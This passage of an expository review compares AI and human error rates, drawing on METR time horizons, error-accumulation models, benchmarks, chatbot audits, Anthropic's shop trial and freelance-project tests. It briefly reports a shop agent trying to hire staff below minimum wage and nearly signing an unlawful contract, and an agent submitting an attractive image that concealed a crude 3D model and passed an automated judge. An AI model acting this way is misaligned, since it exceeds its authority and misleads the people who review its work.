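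In March, METR (2026) explained how that curve can mislead. It predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks. If a model fails a few of them, the fitted slope becomes shallower, which lowers the 80 percent horizon and raises the 50 percent horizon. METR demonstrated this by recalculating the horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The 80 percent horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, but the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical results were strictly better. METR had also just fixed a mistake in its fitting method that had made all the curves too shallow. The original figures for Opus 4.5 predate the fix, so the real mismatch is probably smaller.

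Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks with more flexible curves. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AIs than tasks that take two minutes, though difficulty rises steadily outside that range. If a model succeeds about 80 percent of the time throughout this range, a tiny change in its results could move its 80 percent horizon from 27 minutes to a few minutes.

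### Failure rates that fall

Ord has since given up the constant rate because of work by Gus Hamilton. In a blog post, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

success rate = exp(−(λt)^k)

A smaller λ means fewer failures at every stage, and k determines how the risk of failure changes as the task goes on. If k is 1, the risk is constant, as in Ord's model. If k is below 1, the risk falls, so an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every language model. Most of the leading ones had a k between 0.6 and 0.9, while the people METR tested had a k of about 0.37.

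This accounts for part of the mismatch. With a 50 percent horizon of 289 minutes and a k of 0.6, the 80 percent horizon would be 44 minutes instead of 93. With the human k, it would be about 14 minutes. The measured 27 minutes lies between the 14 and the 44. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord writes that he had therefore expected Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to the human value. Hamilton's estimate of the model's k was similar to those for other models, which Ord finds puzzling, though he suspects noise.

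Hamilton suggests that people have a lower k because they are better at correcting their errors. But k can also fall below 1 without any error correction when the data mixes easy and hard tasks, because the hard ones fail early and the remaining ones are easier. METR's finding that GPT-5 always solves some two-hour tasks and always fails others suggests that this mixing explains much of why k falls below 1.

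The choice of curve greatly affects the estimated horizon at high reliability, though it hardly matters near 50 percent. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Hamilton's 99 percent horizon is one-twentieth as long as METR's.

### How people do on longer tasks

People also fail more often as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues report that METR's professionals succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95 percent) at the tasks that take seconds, but in 286 of 558 (51 percent) at the longer ones.

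People's success rate falls more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate predicts. Ord points out that on METR's graph, people succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and still more than 20 percent of the time on 12-hour tasks. He mistakenly gives the constant-rate prediction for 12 hours as 6.25 percent. By his own rule, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, which gives about 0.4 percent, so people beat the prediction by even more than he thought.

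Ord notes that this slower decline could come from averaging over people of different ability. If half of them had a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half 12 hours, the group would succeed on 52 percent of 1.5-hour tasks and 25 percent of 12-hour tasks. That is close to METR's figures, even though each person's failure rate is constant. So the slower decline doesn't prove that people are better at recovering from mistakes.

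The human results are also an unreliable baseline. METR says its professionals often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's difficulty. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* shows how much this matters. It defines a model's horizon as the longest task on which the model is more reliable than METR's professionals. This was about 4.5 hours for GPT-5. For Claude Opus 4.5 it was 444 billion minutes, because the success-rate curves for the model and the professionals barely cross. If better-motivated people would succeed twice as often on the longest tasks, the figure for Opus 4.5 drops to 36 minutes. The post warns against taking the 444 billion literally and asks for better human data.

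### Errors that build up

Ord's model describes how often agents fail but explains little about what goes wrong inside them. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose a mechanism for errors in transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. It applies to long, repetitive tasks, such as adding long numbers or reversing a list, where each step requires the model to pick out a few symbols and ignore the rest.

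Their idea is that the model picks out the right symbols only approximately. Each small inaccuracy is harmless, but together they grow with the length of the task, and the model outputs a wrong symbol once the total crosses a threshold. If c is the length of the task, they get

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Γ(x) is the integral of t^(x−1) e^(−t) from zero to infinity, and γ(x, y) is the same integral from zero to y, so the ratio γ(x, y)/Γ(x) is always between 0 and 1. The formula's two parameters, r and q, depend on the model and the prompt. The parameter r measures how noisy the model is at each symbol, and q is roughly the number of plausible wrong directions in which an error can push the answer.

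When q is 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). Using an invented r of 0.0001, the table compares this formula with a constant chance of error per step that gives the same accuracy at length 100.

| Length of task | Errors build up | Constant chance of error per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 100% | 91% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |

A model whose errors build up looks almost perfect on short tasks, then gets worse quickly as tasks get longer. Someone who tests it only at length 50 would badly overestimate how well it does at length 200.

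Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using 200,000 different prompts. Unlike the simple constant-chance formula, it fitted most of the results very well, but it was noticeably off in some cases and failed completely in one until they changed the problem. They also chose r and q separately for each model and task, which makes a good fit easier. A version in which errors build up more slowly fitted about as well, so the results support the formula's general shape better than its exact mechanism.

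Raju and Netrapalli's results make it more plausible that a model that fails on a long puzzle has a workable method but executes it imprecisely, as a person might with a 50-digit sum. Other researchers had taken such failures as a sign that the models' reasoning collapses. Raju and Netrapalli's explanation doesn't cover the car wash question, which is only a few words long.

### The same request three times

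*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) measured consistency on tasks closer to everyday life. It has 240 tasks for an in-car voice assistant with 58 tools for things like navigation, charging and email. In 100 tasks, the request is straightforward. In 90, it is impossible because a tool or some information is missing, and the assistant has to admit this. The other 50 are ambiguous. For example, if a driver asks for a route to Paris and there are several, the assistant should look for a stored preference and ask the driver only if it can't find one.

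Each model tried each task three times. GPT-5 handled 68 percent of the ambiguous requests correctly at least once, but only 36 percent all three times. No model handled more than 50 percent of these requests correctly all three times, usually because models acted before they had the information they needed. Across all three types of task, the best models succeeded all three times on 54 percent of tasks.

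GPT-5 therefore failed 32 percent of the ambiguous requests every time and had mixed results on another 32 percent. It passed 36 percent in all three runs, so if every request had been equally hard for it, it would have passed about 98 percent at least once. The nearly even split between requests it always, sometimes and never passed looks a lot like METR's result for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks. In Opper's ten-run car wash test, some models were also always right and others sometimes right, but most were never right.

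Some of the inconsistency may come from the test, because another language model plays the driver and can word its messages differently in each run. Kirmayr and colleagues also didn't test human assistants. Still, drivers have little reason to expect a wrong route from an assistant that gave them the right one the day before.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran two benchmarks on 15 models released over 24 months. They concluded that large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Their overall reliability score combines consistency, how well a model copes with rewordings and technical faults, and how well its stated confidence matches its results.

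Their definition of consistency differs from the one used here, which affects what the slow progress means. A model that succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task gets a consistency score of (2p − 1)² for that task. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time therefore drops from a perfect 1 to 0, although any user would prefer the improved model. The measure also penalises models for reaching the same correct result by different routes or at different costs. The finding is a good reason not to infer reliability from accuracy, but it doesn't show that users of newer models meet as many failures as before.

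### Twenty attempts at one analysis

Failures also differ in size. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Codex 5.2 on the task from a 2016 statistics competition. Contestants had to write one script that would estimate a treatment's effect in 7,700 datasets they couldn't see. The researchers gave the model the human teams' instructions and collected 20 separate scripts.

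Three scripts crashed. Eight did about as well as the middling human entries, and none matched the best. Five had enormous errors, averaging between 3 and 219 billion standard deviations of the outcome. For comparison, statisticians call an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large. The causes were subtle mistakes, such as giving extra weight to the observations with the most estimation error. A user who asked for one script would have had a 40 percent chance of getting one that crashed or was wildly wrong.

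The human experts did better on average and varied less, but the comparison isn't quite even. The human scripts came from different teams, which presumably submitted work they were happy with, while the model's were 20 first attempts. A direct comparison of consistency would require the same statistician to start from scratch 20 times. Some of the human entries also came from the organisers, who combined the best methods after the competition ended.

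An error of 100 billion standard deviations is also easy to catch. A statistician who tested the script on made-up data with a known answer would probably see it at once, and a model told to do the same might too. The worst results are therefore better evidence of how the model performs when its work goes unchecked than of what it can do with a test run.

### Whether the gap grows at high reliability

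According to the forum post on the 444 billion minutes, GPT-5 had longer horizons than METR's professionals at both 50 and 80 percent success. People who distrust language models often argue that models match people at 50 percent but fall far behind when a job has to go right nearly every time. METR's data doesn't support this for success rates up to 80 percent. On software tasks with clear instructions, the models did better than the people on the shorter tasks but worse on the longest.

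Nobody knows models' 99 percent horizon, the length of task they can complete 99 percent of the time. METR estimates that measuring it would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2 percent of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would appear to have no 99 percent horizon.

Human error rates are just as uncertain. METR's professionals failed 5 percent of the tasks that take seconds, but METR also mentions research that puts human failure on trivial tasks at 0.5 to 1 percent. People's error rates probably depend a lot on how much they care about the result. Someone paid to click through short questions has less reason to check an answer than someone about to send an invoice.

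The gap probably grows when high reliability is required and people have both a reason and the time to check their work. The 20 statistics scripts support this, as does the reader who made many slips in Sotala's sliding puzzle but corrected them before answering. The gap should grow most on tasks where models perceive images poorly, since METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software tasks.

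METR notes that some jobs are worth handing over to a model only if it succeeds at least 98 percent of the time. If it gets nine of ten invoices right and nobody can tell which one is wrong, someone still has to check all ten.

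## Error rates in ordinary use

For decades, researchers have measured how often people make mistakes in work such as checking invoices. Their figures give a rough idea of how reliable a model has to be to match an office worker.

### People's mistakes in routine work

The best-known figures come from Raymond Panko, who studies spreadsheet errors. In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016), he puts people's error rate at 1 to 5 percent for simple but nontrivial actions, such as writing a formula or a line of code.

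In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people working alone built spreadsheets and got 3.9 percent of the cells wrong on average. *What We Know; What We Think* (2008) explains that participants in such experiments worked from word problems with known solutions, so the experimenters could find every error. Panko also cites four large collections of industrial code inspections, which found faults in 1.9 to 3.7 percent of lines.

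Such rates add up quickly. Panko (2008) calculates in *Thinking is Bad* that a spreadsheet with ten formulas has an 18 percent chance of containing an error if 2 percent of formulas are wrong, and a 40 percent chance if 5 percent are. Professional auditors and other inspectors spent several days on each of 85 spreadsheets that organisations used, and found errors in 94 percent of them. Companies may send auditors their most complicated spreadsheets, so the share for all spreadsheets could be lower.

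Some of the mistakes look a lot like the car wash mistake. In one experiment, participants had to work out the cost of a wall built by crews of two, working three eight-hour days. The labour came to 2 × 3 × 8 = 48 hours. Many participants left out the size of the crew, the number of days or the hours per day, although the task stated all three. Omissions made up 53 percent of the errors.

Error rates also depend on working conditions. Panko reproduces multipliers that the human reliability researchers Swain and Guttmann published in 1983. In jobs that require diagnosis and decisions, moderately high stress multiplies the normal error rate by five for an experienced worker and by ten for a novice. If an experienced worker normally makes mistakes in 1.2 percent of steps, the rates under stress are 6 percent for that worker and 12 percent for a novice. The normal rate also doubles under very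 low stress, when workers are bored.

People are much worse at finding mistakes than at avoiding them. In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people inspecting spreadsheets found an average of 60 percent of the errors. A programmer inspecting code alone finds only 20 to 40 percent.

### Audits of chatbot answers

Several groups have recently checked how often chatbots and AI search summaries get realistic questions wrong. In a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, professional journalists rated more than 3,000 answers about the news.

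Two audits tested chatbots' answers about the US midterm elections of November 2026. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes one by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), which asked seven chatbots and search tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, real voters' questions. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) describes the other, by Forum AI, a company that evaluates models.

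Two more studies covered AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's Gemini model writes above search results. WashU (2026), the news service of Washington University in St. Louis, reports that the political scientist Jacob Montgomery and his co-authors ran 55,393 searches on trending topics and compared the summaries with the pages they cited. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test with marking schemes written by physicians.

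| Audit | What the auditors counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EBU and BBC | News answers with a significant issue of any kind | 45% |
| EBU, same study | News answers with a major accuracy problem | about 20% |
| IFPG | Election answers with a clear factual error | 5.1% |
| IFPG | Answers on how to vote that were outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| Forum AI | Election answers with at least one factual error | nearly 40% |
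| WashU | Claims that the cited pages contradicted or didn't support | 11% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health summaries containing a harmful or inaccurate claim that physicians had anticipated | 22.2% |

The error rates in the two election audits differ by a factor of almost eight, though both audits counted answers with factual errors. Infobae points out that the news agency AFP, its source for the Forum AI result, didn't report how many questions Forum AI asked or how it scored the answers. Without that information, readers can't tell whether Forum AI asked harder questions, tested worse models or marked more strictly.

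Some models made far more errors than others in IFPG's audit. Claude and Copilot made three-quarters of the clear errors, and Claude gave wrong or outdated information on one in three voting questions. Asked about a congressional district in Michigan, for example, it gave registration deadlines later than the real ones. Anthropic objected that IFPG had run part of the audit through a programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared this interface with the ordinary website and found similar results.

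IFPG's 5.1 percent for chatbots can't be compared directly with Panko's 3.9 percent for people, because Panko counted wrong cells, whereas IFPG counted answers with at least one error, and an answer can contain many claims. If each answer made ten independent claims (an invented number), IFPG's result would mean that about 0.5 percent of claims are wrong, and Forum AI's would mean about 5 percent. The first rate is below Panko's range for people, and the second is at the top of it. Even this comparison is very rough, because making a claim about an election is a different kind of task from writing a spreadsheet formula.

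The results of Montgomery's study depend heavily on whether one counts claims or whole summaries. The cited pages supported about 89 percent of claims, but only 41.9 percent of summaries had support for every claim. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), the paper behind the WashU report, extracted 98,020 claims from 7,491 summaries, or about 13 per summary. If unsupported claims occurred independently, only about 22 percent of summaries would have none. The actual share is higher, so unsupported claims must be concentrated in some of the summaries.

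An unsupported claim may still be true. The 11 percent includes 7 points for claims that the researchers couldn't find in the text they had collected and 4 points for claims that a cited page contradicted. Montgomery and his co-authors call the 11 percent an upper limit, because they couldn't fully collect sources like forum threads and some pages may have changed between the search and the check. Agnoli and colleagues also found no relation between how well the sources supported a summary and how accurate the summary was by the physicians' standards.

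The 22.2 percent error rate in the health result covers only questions for which physicians had written down a specific bad claim to watch for, so it isn't the rate for all health summaries. Overall, the summaries got 38.2 percent of the available points, but much of the loss came from things they left out. They got 54.2 percent of the points for accuracy and 21.6 percent of those for completeness. GPT-4.1 did the grading, though on a sample of answers its grades matched physicians' grades slightly more closely than the physicians' grades matched each other.

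A person could easily make some of the errors in these audits. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes how the British fact-checking charity asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, one question was how many migrants had arrived in Britain by small boat in the first half of 2026. Gemini took the total up to and including 1 August, which was 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals to get 12,210, but left in the arrivals from 1 August. It is harder to imagine a British adult making DeepSeek's mistake, which was to name Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

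### Doctors and chatbots on the same questions

None of the results in the table includes a human score on the same questions. A few comparisons in medicine do include people.

*Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* used the same scoring system for human experts' and chatbots' answers about weight-loss surgery. It counted 17.34 percent of the experts' answers as incorrect, compared with 5.36 percent of the chatbots'. ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 gave no incorrect answers, while 12.5 percent of Llama's answers were incorrect.

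"Incorrect" included answers that left out key information, which favors longer answers. But the experts also more often gave answers in the more serious category of completely inaccurate, potentially harmful or misleading, at 9.84 percent compared with about 2.7 percent for the chatbots. The models are old, so newer ones might do even better, though the questions test knowledge rather than the kind of planning that models get wrong in the car wash example.

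*Human vs. artificial intelligence* reached the opposite overall result, with physicians outperforming ChatGPT on real questions about medication. But it doesn't provide comparable error rates, because a different investigator looked for errors in each set of answers, and the two then selected the three most clinically relevant errors from each set. The evaluators could also tell which answers came from ChatGPT at least 98.6 percent of the time, so any prejudice for or against chatbots could have affected their ratings. ChatGPT's answers had a median length of 186 words, compared with 77 for the physicians' answers.

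### A shop and 240 freelance projects

An agent that runs a business or completes a commission has many more chances to go wrong than a chatbot that answers one question. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop run by a modified Claude with help from the safety company Andon Labs. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month and lost money. In the second phase, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 took over with better tools and stricter procedures, and the shop rarely had a losing week.

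Claudius still made some strange decisions. When an employee reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It was also about to agree to a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price when another employee explained that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Few human shopkeepers would have known about the onion law, but most would know to ask the owner before hiring a guard.

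Anthropic didn't count how many decisions Claudius made or got wrong, and no human ran the same shop for comparison. The employees were also trying to trick Claudius, which customers in an ordinary shop do less often. The trial shows that such mistakes happen and that procedures reduce them, but an error rate can't be calculated from it.

Freelance work provides a defined set of tasks from which to calculate an error rate. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test built from real commissions in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the test contains 240 projects representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work. Three people compare each agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the agent succeeds if the majority judge its work at least as good.

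The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects at launch. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer scores of 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder reported 16.1 percent for Fable 5 when evaluators had judged only 218 of its projects.

An agent can fail 84 percent of projects without making obvious mistakes in all of them. Fable 5's design for an engagement ring, for example, looked good at first but had crudely rounded prongs. The Center for AI Safety judged it unprofessional, but most adults couldn't have made a better one.

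The human score is 100 percent by definition, as with the panel on ARC-AGI-2, because the professional's own work sets the standard. A fair human baseline would be the score of a second professional on the same 240 projects, which would surely be below 100 percent because evaluators would sometimes prefer the first one's work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, also caution that the projects are more self-contained than most jobs, so the scores may miss mistakes that come from misunderstanding colleagues or forgetting what happened last week.

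### Code at one company

Workplace records come closer to a matched comparison, because they can show the same people's work before and after they started using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 *pull requests* (proposed sets of changes to a program) from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers used Cursor and Claude Code, but the records don't show which model they used at any given time.

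The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Some of this increase was company-wide, and He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI itself raised the number by a factor of 1.46. By the end, the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored.

If AI had filled the code with serious mistakes, the company would probably have rejected or undone many more changes. The share of pull requests it accepted fell from 91 to 85 percent, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. After adjusting for size, the company accepted AI-authored pull requests about as often as others by the same developer in the same month.

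The evidence is slightly less reassuring than the flat rates suggest. The share of pull requests that were not accepted rose from 9 to 15 percent, although developers abandon pull requests for many reasons. By one estimate, bug fixes per developer also grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. He and colleagues can't tell whether these fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones from AI.

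Reviewers also had less time to find mistakes. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that got a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. AI tools reviewed most of the code instead. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found a similar pattern in open-source projects, where most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. A high acceptance rate is weaker evidence of good code when fewer people check it.

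He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, but they can't rule out undiscovered defects. Their results are still good evidence that coding models make few enough mistakes for a company to use them for most of its work.

### What users hide and miss

Unlike a test with known answers, field data can show how often mistakes cause trouble in real work and how much work it takes to deal with them. At the company in He and colleagues' study, for example, each reviewer's load doubled, and AI-authored pull requests took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

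But users choose which tasks to give a model. Someone who has learned that a chatbot misreads clocks stops sending it photos of clocks, and the mistake disappears from the records even though the model hasn't improved. People also give better models longer jobs, which can hide an improvement.

Users also correct many mistakes without telling anyone. The records in the study by He and colleagues start when a developer submits a pull request, so they omit bad code the developer deleted before then. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model gets 50 of 1,000 tasks wrong. If users notice 60 percent of the mistakes, as in Panko's spreadsheet experiments, they find 30 and miss 20. If they quietly fix the 25 easy ones and report the other five, the company's records show an error rate of 0.5 percent instead of 5 percent.

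Audits avoid these problems because the auditors choose the questions and check every answer, but the questions may not be typical. Montgomery's searches were about trending topics, and Agnoli and colleagues used long questions written for a test, so neither study gives the error rate for an average Google search.

### Whether an unexpected mistake costs more

If a model's mistakes are harder to anticipate than a person's, as Schneier and Sanders argue, a model could cause its users more trouble than a person with the same error rate would.

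Let e be the error rate, d the share of mistakes that a checker catches, f the cost of fixing a mistake and h the cost of missing one. The average cost of mistakes per task is then

e × (d × f + (1 − d) × h)

Suppose the error rate e is 5 percent, a fix costs $10 and a missed mistake costs $500. If the checker catches 60 percent of mistakes, mistakes cost an average of $10.30 per task. If the checker catches only 20 percent, they cost $20.10. So the same error rate can cost about twice as much if the mistakes are harder to catch.

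The argument therefore depends on whether unfamiliar mistakes are harder to catch. Panko's figures show that how often people catch a mistake depends heavily on its type. In one study, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 10 percent of them found each of the three hardest, and fewer than 60 percent found even the simplest. These were all ordinary human errors, so familiarity doesn't make a mistake easy to catch. People are especially bad at noticing that something is missing, such as the car in a plan for a trip to the car wash.

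The freelance projects provide more direct evidence. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its pass rate on older models' work matched the human evaluators'. On newer models' work, the judge was far too lenient, passing 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's, while the human evaluators passed 6.3 percent and 8.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but anyone who opened the 3D file would see that the actual model was a crude, misshapen block.

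A check that works on familiar mistakes can therefore fail on new ones. However, the judge was an AI that had trouble using the software, and the human evaluators still caught these failures. The newer models' work may also have been harder to judge because it was better, rather than because its mistakes were unfamiliar.

A checker that misses the same mistakes doesn't help much either. Anthropic gave Claudius a manager called Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model. Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them, and didn't flag any problem with the onion contract. Requiring Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer worked better.

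Some unexpected mistakes do unusually little harm because they are obviously absurd, like the enormous errors in some of the 20 statistics scripts. The more harmful ones look normal, like a registration deadline that is a few days late. This suggests that how plausible a mistake looks matters more than how unfamiliar it is, though the evidence is indirect. Researchers could test this by hiding equal numbers of typical human and typical model mistakes in the same documents and counting how many of each kind editors find.

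### Where the human figure is missing

The gap in everyday use probably varies a lot by type of work. The older chatbots made fewer mistakes than experts on written questions about weight-loss surgery, and AI doesn't seem to have caused a sudden drop in code quality at He and colleagues' company. Agents still fall short of accepted professional work on most freelance projects, although the best score rose more than sixfold in less than a year.

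The audits of news, election and health answers described here give no error rate for people doing the same tasks, and neither does Anthropic's shop trial. These studies show that models make mistakes often enough to matter, especially when a wrong date could keep someone from voting, but they can't show that people would make fewer. Panko's 1 to 5 percent can't be used for the comparison, because it comes from different tasks and counts mistakes in a different way.

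The right human comparison also depends on whom the user would otherwise have asked. A county election official would almost certainly beat Claude on registration deadlines, but a neighbour might not. IFPG could test this by asking election offices and a random sample of voters with internet access the same questions, and marking their answers by the same rules as the chatbots'.
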